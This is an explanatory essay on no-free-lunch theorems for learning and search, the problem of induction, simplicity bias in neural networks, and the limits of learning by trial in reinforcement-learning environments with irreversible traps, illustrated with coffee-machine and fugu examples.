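Prediction is different from search. Suppose a flatmate watches the tenant test all 1,048,576 settings of a needle machine and predicts whether each cup will be good or bad before she tastes it. If he says "bad" every time, he is wrong only about the one good cup.

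We can also let him give probabilities and add −log₂ p bits to his loss whenever something happens that he gave probability p. If he considers every position for the good cup equally likely, his loss over the whole series is exactly 20 bits. Someone who knew the answer from the start would have a loss only 20 bits lower.

Sterkenburg gives the general guarantee behind such results. A predictor can combine the forecasts of many others, giving forecaster i an initial weight of w(i). Its total loss then exceeds forecaster i's by at most −log₂ w(i) bits on any sequence of outcomes, however long. If the weights favour short programs, the extra loss from not knowing a simple pattern in advance is roughly the length of its program. This bound supports the claim in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a preference for simplicity is sufficient for learning on simple data.

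Predictors can still fail on a simple function if they see the wrong examples. Lattimore and Hutter describe sixteen binary strings, from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first digit. A learner who sees only the first eight sees only the label 0, so the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. Choosing the examples at random makes this kind of failure unlikely. In their main result on the universal distribution, they prove only that some algorithm does better than guessing when nearly all the labels are known, and they call this result "extremely weak".

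A searcher has to choose which options to test. She can test an option to learn about the function or because she expects it to be the best. Everitt and colleagues name the conflict between these aims as one reason why search is harder than prediction. The flatmate can correctly predict a million cups from the needle machine without knowing where the good one is, but the tenant has to find it.

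## What the theorems imply about induction and general intelligence

A flatmate who has watched the tenant taste some settings and predicts how the others will taste is learning from examples. Wolpert (1996) proved a no-free-lunch theorem for this task in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, a year before his theorem with Macready about search. Some readers take it to show that nobody can justify learning from experience, and others take it to show that no machine can be generally intelligent.

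### The theorem about learning from examples

The rule the flatmate tries to predict is the *target function*. It is the same kind of thing as an objective function, but he wants to know all its values, not just where it is highest. The examples he has seen form the *training set*, and a *learning algorithm* is a procedure that turns any training set into predictions for the remaining cases. His *off-training-set error* is the share of those predictions that are wrong.

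Suppose each setting of the three-switch machine makes good or bad coffee. The tenant has tasted six of the eight settings and all six were bad. Four functions fit these results, because each of the two remaining settings can be good or bad. Whatever the flatmate predicts, he gets both cups right on one of the four functions, one cup right on two, and neither right on the last, so his average error over the four functions is 1/2.

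To prove the general case, suppose u settings remain outside the training set. Any set of predictions for them is wrong in exactly k places on C(u, k) of the functions that fit the training set, where C(u, k) is the number of ways to choose k settings out of u. That number doesn't depend on the predictions, and the same is true for every training set, so all learning algorithms make k errors equally often over the set of all functions. Predicting that a pattern will continue therefore does no better on average than predicting that it will reverse.

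The theorem holds only if the error leaves out the cases already seen. If the flatmate's score also covered the six cups the tenant has tasted, the tenant could get those right from memory, and his average error would fall to 1/8. The theorem also doesn't hold for every way of scoring errors. Suppose the tenant predicts scores from 0 to 10, and his penalty is the square of the difference between the predicted and actual scores. Averaged over all functions, his penalty per cup is 10 points if he always predicts 5 and 35 if he always predicts 10, so he does better by staying near the middle even though he has learned nothing.

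### Hume's problem of induction

In 1739 the philosopher David Hume argued that our observations, however regular, don't justify any conclusions about what we haven't observed. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* presents this argument alongside Wolpert's result.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) divides Hume's argument into two parts. Logic alone can't show that induction will work, because we can suppose without contradiction that it will fail. We also can't appeal to its past success, because that would assume that the past is a guide to the future, which is what we wanted to show. The sceptical conclusion that nothing justifies induction requires both parts.

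Wolpert's theorem belongs to the first part. It states that a method fails in as many of the cases that logic leaves open as it succeeds in. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three mornings there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting each morning's result from the earlier ones. Each rule is right every time in one history, wrong every time in another, wrong once in three histories and wrong twice in the other three.

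The theorem is stronger than Hume's first point in one respect. Hume doubted whether nature would stay the same. Even though the coffee machine in the example never changes, the flatmate can't do better than chance on average, because the untasted settings need not resemble the tasted ones. But the theorem has no counterpart to Hume's second point, so it doesn't by itself rule out every justification of induction.

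### The match between a method and its problems

A method that does no better than chance over all functions can do very well on the functions people actually meet. Wolpert expresses this with a formula. For a search algorithm, the probability of a given score is

Σ P(f) × D(f)

where the sum covers all functions, P(f) is the probability of meeting the function f, and D(f) is the probability that the algorithm gets that score on f. Mathematicians call such a sum an inner product of two lists of numbers. The list D depends only on the algorithm and the list P only on the world, so performance depends on how well the two lists match.

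For example, one tenant with the three-position dial tests A and then B. Another tests C first, then A if C was good or B if C was bad. The table shows each tenant's chances of finding a good cup within two tests.

| Functions that are equally likely | A, then B | C first |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| The four that never get worse from A to C | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| The four that never get better from A to C | 3/4 | 1/2 |

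The formula for learning uses the probabilities of the functions given the training set. Suppose that, after six bad cups, the probability that the last two settings are also bad is 0.7, and each of the other three possibilities has probability 0.1. The flatmate's expected error is then 0.2 if he predicts two bad cups and 0.8 if he predicts two good ones.

### Choosing the method that did worst

Researchers often don't know which learning algorithm matches their problem, so they use *cross-validation*. They hold back part of the data, train several algorithms on the rest, and choose the one that makes the fewest errors on the held-back part. This seems to find a good match without assuming anything about the world.

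Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same list of favourite algorithms. One chooses among them by cross-validation, and the other by *anti-cross-validation*, which means choosing the algorithm that makes the most errors on the held-back data. Each scientist follows a fixed rule that turns a training set into predictions, so the theorem treats each as a learning algorithm, and the two perform equally well on average over all functions.

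In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) considers a case with two candidate algorithms. The majority rule predicts that every new cup will be like most of the cups so far, and the minority rule predicts the opposite. If all settings are good or all are bad, cross-validation chooses the majority rule and is always right, while anti-cross-validation is always wrong.

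Now suppose the first six cups are good and the last two are bad. Cross-validation again chooses the majority rule, which gets both remaining cups wrong, while anti-cross-validation gets both right. The candidates always make opposite predictions, and so do the two scientists, so whenever one scientist does better than chance, the other does worse. *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation* (Zhu and Rohwer, 1996) also gives numerical examples to show that the theorem applies to cross-validation.

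Wolpert admits that it is hard to produce functions on which anti-cross-validation wins. The majority rule helps explain why. Suppose the flatmate tastes three randomly chosen settings of the three-switch machine and uses the majority rule for the other five.

| Good settings out of eight | Number of functions | Majority rule's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 2 | 0% |
| 1 or 7 | 16 | 12.5% |
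| 2 or 6 | 56 | 35.7% |
| 3 or 5 | 112 | 55.4% |
| 4 | 70 | 62.9% |

The majority rule averages exactly 50 per cent over all 256 functions. It does worse than chance on 182 of them because, when good and bad settings are about equally common, each good cup he tastes leaves fewer good ones among the rest. But it never does much worse than chance, and it is perfect on the simplest machines. It beats the minority rule by 100 percentage points on two functions and never loses to it by more than 26 points. Wolpert speculates that such an imbalance might eventually justify cross-validation, though nobody has shown that it does.

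### The reply that the world is ordered

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, made the objection on Arbital that people live in only one, unusually ordered universe. This objection applies to learning as well as to search. Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, adds that inventing a technology or carrying out a plan is very different from guessing die rolls.

Wolpert agrees that the world isn't uniform, and says this is why some algorithms do better than others in practice. But he argues that non-uniformity "by itself" gives no guidance about which algorithm to use. The dial example supports this. A machine whose coffee never gets worse from A to C and one whose coffee never gets better are both orderly, but they favour different tenants, so a tenant who knows only that her machine is orderly still can't tell where to start.

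Yudkowsky's reply shows that the theorem doesn't imply that learning fails in the real world, but it doesn't identify a method that works. Wolpert is right to ask for a particular regularity. But he can't shift the burden of proof to people who use standard methods by averaging over all distributions instead of all functions, because he would have to defend that average too.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald press this objection. They say critics of the theorem have wrongly accepted the task of proving that the world is suited to learning, when Wolpert should have to defend the uniform average. Wolpert treats the average only as a mathematical tool. That is consistent, but without a claim about the world, the average can't show that cross-validation and its opposite are equally good in the world. It shows only that we need an assumption to prefer one to the other.

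The theorem also provides a test for explanations of why a learning method works. If an explanation would apply equally well whatever the target function was, it is incomplete. For example, a common claim is that neural networks learn well because a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. This shows that a network can *represent* the right answer, but a complete list of every setting's quality can also represent any function, and it doesn't help predict the quality of an untasted cup. A fuller explanation has to specify a regularity, for instance that similar settings usually make similar coffee, and show that the network's training favours functions with that regularity. An explanation that passes the test may still specify the wrong regularity.

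### Following whoever has been right

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz tried to justify induction without assuming any regularity. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), he defends *meta-induction*, which means making predictions by combining others' forecasts according to each forecaster's past success.

Suppose several friends predict each morning's coffee, and a flatmate who knows nothing about coffee follows whichever friend has the best record. If one friend is always right, the flatmate soon follows that friend. But suppose there are two friends who take turns being right, starting with the second, and the flatmate follows the first whenever their records are tied. The flatmate is then wrong every morning, although each friend is right half the time.

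A flatmate can avoid the problem by giving every friend some weight, and more to those with better records. By the guarantee for combined forecasts in the previous section, a flatmate who starts with ten equally weighted friends loses at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, more than the best of them. This bound holds for any sequence of mornings, however long. Schurz concludes that such methods are the best available policy even if nobody can prove that the future will resemble the past.

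Wolpert accepts that such guarantees hold but denies that they solve Hume's problem. Averaged over all sequences, every way of combining the friends' forecasts is still right half the time. The guarantees compare the flatmate with his friends on the *same* sequence, and the theorem doesn't cover such comparisons. Wolpert adds that the guarantees give no reason to prefer a method on the usual account of rational decisions, which is based on expected results. He also considers them weak for actual science, where researchers compare only a few theories at a time and don't switch after every observation.

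Schurz and Wolpert also disagree about what to treat as equally likely. Schurz prefers to give equal probability to every *frequency* of good cups. On that assumption, after nine good cups in a row, the probability that the tenth is good is 10/11. If every *pattern* of good and bad cups is equally likely instead, the probability stays at 1/2. Wolpert objects that statistical physics, which thousands of experiments support, gives equal weight to patterns. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because physicists give equal weight to the arrangements of particles that have the same energy, and where particles interact, the state of one can still tell us about its neighbours.

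Schurz's guarantee is best understood as advice about which prediction methods to follow. Someone who uses meta-induction won't do much worse than the best method available to them, which is worth knowing when they have no other basis for choosing. If all the available methods are poor, meta-induction will do poorly too, even though some other method may do well. Wolpert is therefore right to reject the claim that meta-induction succeeds whenever any method does.

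### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend ordinary learning methods in a similar way. The theorem treats a learning algorithm as a rule that takes only data as input. Many standard methods also require a *model*, such as a list of the rules that the user considers plausible. The model contains the assumption about the world. We can require the method to do well *if* the model is good.

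For cross-validation, they prove a guarantee of this kind. Suppose the tenant tastes n settings picked at random, trains m candidate algorithms on half of the results and chooses between them with the other half. Her expected error is then at most

(expected error of the best candidate) + √(ln m / n)

With two candidates and 1,000 cups, the extra term is 2.6 percentage points, and with a million candidates and 10,000 cups, it is only 3.7 points. The result holds for every target function. By the same calculation, anti-cross-validation comes within the same distance of the *worst* candidate, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider it absurd to call the two methods equally justified.

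This seems to contradict Wolpert's theorem. The guarantee's inclusion of cups already tasted doesn't explain the apparent conflict when there are many settings. A thousand cups cover less than a millionth of the settings of a 30-switch machine, so counting them hardly changes the error over all cups.

The two results are compatible because anti-cross-validation can have the lower expected error only when the candidates' errors are close. With two candidates and 1,000 cups, they must be within 5.3 points of each other. When one candidate is much better than the other, cross-validation finds it. If all functions were equally likely, the candidates would nearly always have errors close to 50 per cent, and it would hardly matter which one she chose.

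Wolpert objects that such guarantees fix the target function and average over possible training sets, whereas the tenant knows her training set but not the function. He had already warned in 1996 that a low error on a large training set doesn't make a low error on new cases probable, even when the rule comes from a restricted class. He is right about this too, because that conclusion requires an assumption about how probable each function was to begin with. If all functions were equally likely, a rule from a short list would almost never fit a thousand random cups well, and one that did would have fitted them by luck.

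Which result matters more depends on an old dispute in statistics. Cross-validation rarely misleads, whatever the function is, and that is a real advantage for someone choosing a procedure before seeing any data. Someone deciding how far to trust a particular prediction also needs probabilities for the functions. Neither result shows whether the tenant's list of candidates is any good. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), Sterkenburg accepts that no model has a justification that holds in every situation. Defending a model takes further assumptions, which need defending in turn, and this soon leads back to Hume's problem of induction.

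Modern neural networks fit the account less well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that such a network usually has enough parameters to represent almost any continuous function, so there is hardly any restriction on the rules it could learn. The assumption that makes it work must lie partly in the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data.

### What neural networks prefer

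In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues measured this preference for simplicity in versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They used short arithmetic formulas to generate sequences of numbers, then calculated the probabilities the models gave to them. Multiplying i by i + 2, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The average probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer, roughly as it would under the universal distribution. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than a much smaller one did.

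GPT-3 might have learned this preference from human writing. To check, the researchers also tested an untrained GPT-2 with random parameters. They had it generate sequences of ten binary symbols and measured complexity by the length of the shortest repeating block, so a constant sequence has complexity 1 and an alternating one has complexity 2. Simple sequences again appeared exponentially more often than complex ones, and training strengthened the preference.

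Another experiment used image-processing networks, which are designed to exploit the fact that neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images with one pixel for each column. The order of the pixels meant nothing, but the networks still predicted well. They also calculated an upper limit on each network's error on new cases by adding a penalty for the network's compressed size to its error on the training examples. This limit was close to the actual error.

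The researchers also derived a no-free-lunch theorem from compression. If a program predicts labels well, they can be stored in less space, because only its mistakes need recording. Random labels can almost never be compressed this way. For a 20-switch machine whose settings are randomly labelled good or bad, a prediction program of 10,000 bits can save at most about 10,000 of the 1,048,576 bits needed to list the labels. Its average loss must therefore be at least about 0.99 bits per setting, compared with 1 bit for tossing a coin.

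Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should "play no part" in discussions of which assumptions to build into a model. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. They show that real data tend to be compressible and that networks have a matching preference for simplicity, which explains why one type of network can succeed on so many subjects. This is the kind of explanation the theorems require. It doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction, because the evidence that data are compressible comes from data people have already collected. A preference for simplicity also doesn't guarantee that a network finds every simple rule. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, do a limited amount of computing for each input and fail on some simple problems with a recursive structure, where the solution repeatedly applies the same step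 to its own result.

### Whether the theorems rule out general intelligence

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out general artificial intelligence if "general" means successful on every conceivable function, because no algorithm does better than chance over all problems. But no human is generally intelligent in that sense either, and few people who discuss general intelligence have functions with random values in mind.

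Yudkowsky objects that the argument would also rule out human intelligence. The brain is a physical system that learns from examples, so the theorem applies to it as it does to a computer. Since people do science and run companies, the theorem can't rule out a machine that does these things at least as well. The objection doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine, or how far beyond human ability one could go.

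Byrnes argues that the theorem isn't an obstacle far above that level either. In one of his examples, an AI does the work of the world's research community and produces original scientific papers every few minutes. He then imagines each of those researchers thinking a thousand times faster and copying themselves at will. Neither scenario requires predicting random functions. The theorem is about numbers of examples and errors, not time, so it puts no limit on speed.

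The argument is harder to dismiss when it doesn't rely on the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a 1963 result by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any program that predicts the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a second program can run the first and output the opposite of each prediction. The first program is then wrong every time, while a third program that runs the second gets every symbol right. The second program is only slightly longer than the first, so the sequence needn't be much more complex than the predictor that fails on it. This is a non-trivial no-free-lunch result under this report's definition, because it holds even if we consider only sequences that a program can generate.

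Such a sequence is unlikely to arise by accident, but an opponent who has a copy of the predictor can produce one deliberately. The predictor can avoid this by basing its guesses on coin tosses that the opponent can't see, which makes it right half the time on average. A person whose choices someone else could predict perfectly would be in the same position, so the result doesn't favor humans over machines.

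No program can be a perfect predictor. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report results by Gordon Belot (2021) about learning methods that programs can carry out. On several definitions of success, for every such method there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and some more. One such method can therefore be more general than another, but none is the most general.

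## Irreversible actions and the failure of learning by trial

A flatmate who wrongly predicts the taste of one cup can use his mistake to predict the next one better. A diner who eats badly prepared fugu also learns something, but she dies before she can use it. Her meal leads into a *trap*, a situation from which no later behaviour can recover the value available before it. Death is the extreme case, but a switch setting that burns out the coffee machine also leads into one if the tenant can't afford a replacement.

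In an *ergodic environment*, a learner can reach every state from every other, so no mistake is permanent. Most theory about reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn to act from rewards, makes a similar assumption. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues write in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that only the simplest applications satisfy it.

Ergodicity is a stronger condition than a learner needs. A tenant who breaks her favourite cup can never return to the state in which it was whole, but her coffee tastes just as good from another one. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, therefore call an environment *recoverable* if the best long-run average reward can still be achieved after any finite series of mistakes.

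The speed of recovery also matters. Suppose hard water damages the coffee machine a little every morning. If a week of cleaning always repairs it, the tenant loses only a week even after years of neglect. If the repair takes as many mornings as the neglect lasted, she can still recover, but her loss grows in proportion to the neglect. Ryabko and Hutter prove that quick recovery is enough for learning. A single policy achieves the best long-run average in every environment on a list, even an infinite one, if all of them allow quick recovery. The policy acts on one hypothesis about the environment at a time, tries more promising ones, and drops those that the results contradict.

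### Why the search theorems leave out danger

In Wolpert and Macready's framework, a fatal test counts as one evaluation, like any other. One can try to account for death in the score of the three-position dial by having 0 mean that the cup kills the tenant and giving a search one point if it never meets a 0. This is a legitimate performance measure, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it. A tenant who tests two different positions survives on two of the eight functions, whatever order she chooses. But a tenant who brews her first position again on the second morning survives on four. If she brews it a third time, she still survives on four, while a tenant who has tested all three positions survives on only one.

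The theorem doesn't cover the tenant who plays safe, because she repeats a test. Marshall and Hinton's result that repeating tests lowers performance doesn't apply to her either, since it assumes that a score never falls as the search continues, while a record of survival can only stay the same or get worse. The search theorems can compare different orders for running dangerous tests, but they don't cover the obvious response to danger, which is to stop trying new options and stay with a safe one.

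### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose there are 100 untested actions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being fatal. The probability of surviving all the tests is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each test carries a risk p of death, the chance of surviving n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a risk of 1 per cent per test, the chance of survival is about even after 69 tests and falls below 1 per cent after 459. Someone who wants a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 tests can accept a risk of only about 1 in 10,000 at each.

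An average over many people hides this. If 100 diners each try one of the dishes, about 99 survive, but one diner who tries all 100 will probably die. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) illustrates the difference with a variation of Russian roulette. One round kills one player in six, but a player who plays ten rounds, spinning the cylinder each time, has only a 16 per cent chance of surviving.

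The figure of 37 per cent assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1 per cent chance that the kitchen is contaminated, in which case every dish is deadly. Each dish still carries a 1 per cent risk, but the diner now has a 99 per cent chance of surviving all 100, and if she survives the first, the rest are safe. If exactly one of the 100 dishes is deadly, each again carries a 1 per cent risk, but trying them all is certain to kill her. To decide how many dishes to try, she needs to know how the risks are related as well as how large they are.

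### Two worlds and T meals

One limit on learning by trial requires no assumptions about probability. Suppose a diner chooses between oysters and fugu at each of T meals. Oysters are always worth 1. In the safe world, fugu is worth 2 at every meal. In the deadly world, the first bite of fugu ends all reward, including that meal's. She doesn't know which world she is in, and she can find out only by eating fugu.

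Until she tries the fugu, every meal is the same in both worlds, so she behaves the same way in both. Suppose she eats oysters for s meals and then switches to fugu, with s = T if she never switches. In the safe world, the best policy earns 2T and she earns s + 2(T − s), so her regret is s. In the deadly world, the best policy earns T and she earns s, so her regret is T − s. The two regrets add up to

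s + (T − s) = T

and at least one of them is therefore T/2 or more.

If she survives the fugu and then goes back to oysters, her regret in the safe world grows. Tossing coins to decide when to switch doesn't help, because the regrets add up to at least T for every result of the tosses, and so on average too.

| Policy over 1,000 meals | Regret in the safe world | Regret in the deadly world |
|---|---|---|
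| Fugu from the first meal | 0 | 1,000 |
| Oysters for 500 meals, then fugu | 500 | 500 |
| Oysters only | 1,000 | 0 |

The policy in the middle row has the lowest worst-case regret, but it is hard to recommend. After 500 meals of oysters, the diner has learned nothing about fugu, and the only change is that she has less life left to lose. The derivation shows a limit on what any policy can achieve, but it gives no good reason to adopt the policy that reaches that limit.

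The limit depends on how much she might gain. If safe fugu is worth r instead of 2, the same calculation shows that the larger regret is at least T(r − 1)/r. This bound is only T/11 when r is 1.1, so a diner loses little by ignoring a slightly better dish. It rises to 0.9T when r is 10.

The trap causes all of this. If bad fugu were worth 0 and did no harm, she could try fugu at her first meal and switch to oysters if it was bad. Her regret would then be at most 1, however many meals followed.

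Researchers usually consider a class of problems learnable if some method's regret is guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. Leike and colleagues give the standard comparison, a choice between K options with random rewards and no traps. Worst-case regret in that problem must grow at least in proportion to √(KT), so making four times as many choices need only double it, whereas eating four times as many meals in the oyster and fugu example quadruples the limit.

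*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains a harsher example with two worlds. The agent's first action sends it either to heaven, where every later reward is 1, or to hell, where every later reward is 0. The worlds differ over which action leads where, so no agent can do well in both. The diner has a safe option that this agent lacks, but her regret can still be as large as T/2.

A better way of choosing would not help. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* considers an agent that gives each environment in a class some weight and maximises expected reward under those weights. If some policy reaches the best long-run average reward in every environment in the class, this agent does too. No policy can do so in the diner's two worlds.

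Recent work has found limits of the same form in practical problems. *Online Resource Allocation with an Endogenous Markov State* (2026) studies how to allocate limited resources when current decisions affect future conditions. It gives two cases and shows that any policy that isn't told which one it faces will have regret of at least a fixed multiple of T − 1 in at least one of them.

The diner's limit can be shown with just two worlds, each described in a sentence, without averaging over all conceivable problems. A preference for simple worlds doesn't remove the limit, because neither world is much simpler than the other. The diner's possible loss also grows with the number of meals, whereas even a tenant with a needle machine finds the best setting if she lives long enough, and her average loss per morning then goes to zero.

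For such environments, Ryabko and Hutter define a form of worst-case optimality based on the best average reward still available after the worst possible history. This definition is useful if the worst mistake leaves the diner allergic to shellfish but able to enjoy bread. If a mistake can kill her, the worst-case value is 0, which every policy achieves.

### Where the diner's prior comes from

Several readers of *Winning is Hard* thought that an ordinary calculation of expected value settles the fugu problem. Given a probability for each world, it does. Let p be the diner's probability that she is in the safe world, before she has eaten anything. This is her *prior*. If she eats oysters for s meals and then switches to fugu, her expected total is

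s + 2p(T − s) = 2pT + (1 − 2p)s

She should eat fugu at once (s = 0) if p is above 1/2, and never eat it if p is below 1/2. Waiting and then switching is never better than both, because she learns nothing about fugu from eating oysters.

Her expected regret is then (1 − p)T or pT, whichever is smaller. With p = 0.99, this is 0.01 per meal. A good prior can therefore make the problem nearly harmless on average, although one diner in a hundred still dies. This is consistent with the limit of T/2, which applies to the worse of the two worlds regardless of how probable that world is.

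But the decision now depends entirely on p, which she can't learn by trial in time. While she eats oysters, p doesn't change, because both worlds give her the same results. When she eats the fugu, p moves to 1 or 0, but in the deadly world this happens too late to help her. Suppose she believes that 99 per cent of fugu cooks are competent when only 40 per cent are. She expects 1.98 per meal from fugu, but the true average is 0.8, less than she would get from oysters. She can't discover her error by eating fugu without risking her life.

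The readers were right about how to choose, but the prior has to come from something other than the diner's own experience of eating fugu. Whpearson named genes and culture as sources.

### Agents that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter, proves that it is dangerous to require a learner, without depending on a prior, to eventually behave well in every possible world.

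In their setting, an agent acts forever, and after each action it receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy at any point is the expected total reward from then on, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V be the value of the agent's policy and V* the value of the best policy for its environment, both from the agent's current position.

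*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for such an agent. It is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap V* − V goes to zero in every environment under consideration, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of that gap over all steps so far does. Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, and require this convergence to occur with probability 1.

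A weakly optimal tenant may go on brewing terrible cups forever, for example on mornings 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because the share of such mornings shrinks toward zero. A strongly optimal tenant can't follow this schedule, because the gap between its performance and the best possible would reopen each time. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal if the discount function is computable. Such a policy would have to stop exploring at some point, and the environment could then change without the agent finding out.

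Random exploration avoids this difficulty. If the tenant explores on morning t with probability 1/t, the probability goes to zero, but she never stops for good. She explores about 7 times in the first thousand mornings and about 14 times in the first million. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) describe an agent called Inq, which explores at random and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. They prove that Inq meets the strong standard as long as it doesn't become more and more far-sighted.

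The negative theorem needs one condition on the true environment, the *No Heaven assumption*. Under it, the agent's value doesn't approach 1, which means no course of action brings nearly perfect rewards forever, though perfect rewards may still occur repeatedly. The agent can't rely on this assumption, because it also has to do well in environments that contain a heaven.

The proof can start from a childhood thought of one of the three researchers, who wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

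Suppose an agent has jumped off a certain wall three times and never does so again, although it keeps passing the wall. Suppose a second environment is identical until the fourth jump, after which every reward is perfect forever. As long as the agent doesn't jump, it receives the same observations and rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way. In the second environment, a value of 1 is available whenever the agent reaches the wall, but its actual value stays clearly below 1 because of the No Heaven assumption. The gap V* − V therefore doesn't go to zero, so the agent isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

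A strongly optimal agent must therefore jump a fourth time, and by the same reasoning a fifth, a sixth, and so on without end. The argument applies to any fixed-length plan that a program can carry out, starting from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this the "Try Everything" lemma.

The last step of the proof bounds the agent's chance of survival. Suppose that some such plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time it is tried, for a fixed ε > 0. The agent survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With probability 1, the agent is therefore either destroyed or reaches a state where no such plan is available any more. The same result holds for a weakly optimal agent when the opportunities come up in a positive share of all steps.

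They call an agent *incapacitated* if it can no longer destroy itself. They compare this to a mental hospital, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient the means to kill herself, so a person without any such means has lost most of her ordinary abilities. They add that the word wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself.

### How much the theorem proves

The word "incapacitated" fits only some of the ways the danger can disappear. If an agent's risk of destruction is 1/4 at the first attempt, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, its chance of surviving forever is exactly 1/2. If every plan becomes safer in this way, destruction eventually counts as inaccessible, because the risk falls below any fixed ε. An agent that had made its surroundings thoroughly safe would therefore satisfy the theorem without having lost anything it valued. Cohen,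 Catt and Hutter think an advanced agent in the real world would have lost a great deal. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about the world and not part of the proof.

The theorem also gives no time limit within which the agent will be destroyed. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t and runs a 1 per cent risk of destruction each time it explores. It has about an 87 per cent chance of surviving its first million steps, and that chance falls to one half only after roughly 10³⁰ steps. This simple schedule isn't enough for asymptotic optimality in every environment, but it shows how long destruction can take to become likely.

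The theorem's most important restriction is the range of environments it considers. The proof depends on the agent taking seriously a world in which the fourth jump leads to paradise, then another in which the fifth does. Most people dismiss such worlds and don't jump. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal for agents in dangerous places, but a weaker forecast of what will happen to the agents people build, which may have no guarantee of asymptotic optimality.

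### An agent in a trap counts as optimal

V* is the best value available from the agent's *current* position. For a diner who has died of fugu, the best available value is 0 and her own value is also 0, so there is no gap between them. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out that an agent would count as optimal even if it had walked into a "hell" it couldn't escape. They thought this was probably unavoidable for learning in environments that aren't ergodic.

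If the meals go on forever, eating fugu from the first meal is strongly asymptotically optimal in both of the diner's worlds. In the safe world no choice is better, and in the deadly world she can no longer do any better once she has eaten it. Eating oysters forever is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because in the safe world she could always do better by switching to fugu. Regret compares her results with the best she could have done from the beginning, so in the deadly world it includes the T meals she lost by eating fugu.

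Asymptotic optimality is thus a lenient standard, because it ignores everything the agent has already lost. Cohen, Catt and Hutter observe that this leniency makes their result more substantial. It was already well known that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that contain them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter show that even an agent that only has to do as well as possible from its current situation can't keep out of danger.

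*Thompson sampling*, a popular way of exploring, shows how this happens. The agent picks a world at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between V* and V goes to zero for this method. Suppose a diner who uses it gives the safe world a probability of 1 per cent. On each pick she has a 1 per cent chance of choosing the safe world and ordering the fugu, and eating oysters never changes that probability. If the world is deadly, she has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 picks. Leike and colleagues' guarantee of low regret requires a recoverable environment, and they call this assumption unavoidable.

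### An agent that stops exploring

A *Bayes-optimal* agent, which maximises expected reward according to its prior, need not explore. A diner with p below 1/2 never eats the fugu. The theorem about destruction doesn't apply to her, because she isn't asymptotically optimal.

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run. It gives each environment a probability that depends on the length of its shortest program, as in the universal distribution, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Lattimore and Hutter report Laurent Orseau's 2010 proof that AIXI stops exploring in some environments. They found this surprising because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents strike the right balance between exploring and using what they know.

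Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example with two actions, which might be drinking coffee at home or at a café across the road. The tenant's coffee at home is worth 0.5. The café's coffee is worth 0 until the café changes hands, and 1 from that day on. She thinks there is a 1/2 probability that it never changes hands, and a 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) probability that it does so on day i, counting from day 0. Each day's coffee counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous day's.

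On day 0, the café has already changed hands with probability 1/4. If she tries it then and goes home for good when the coffee is bad, the expected value is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, more than the 0.5 she gets by staying at home. If she tries the café on day 100 and the coffee is still bad, the probability that it never changes hands rises to 102/103. One more visit on any later day is then worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so she stays at home from then on and would not find out if the café changed hands on day 101.

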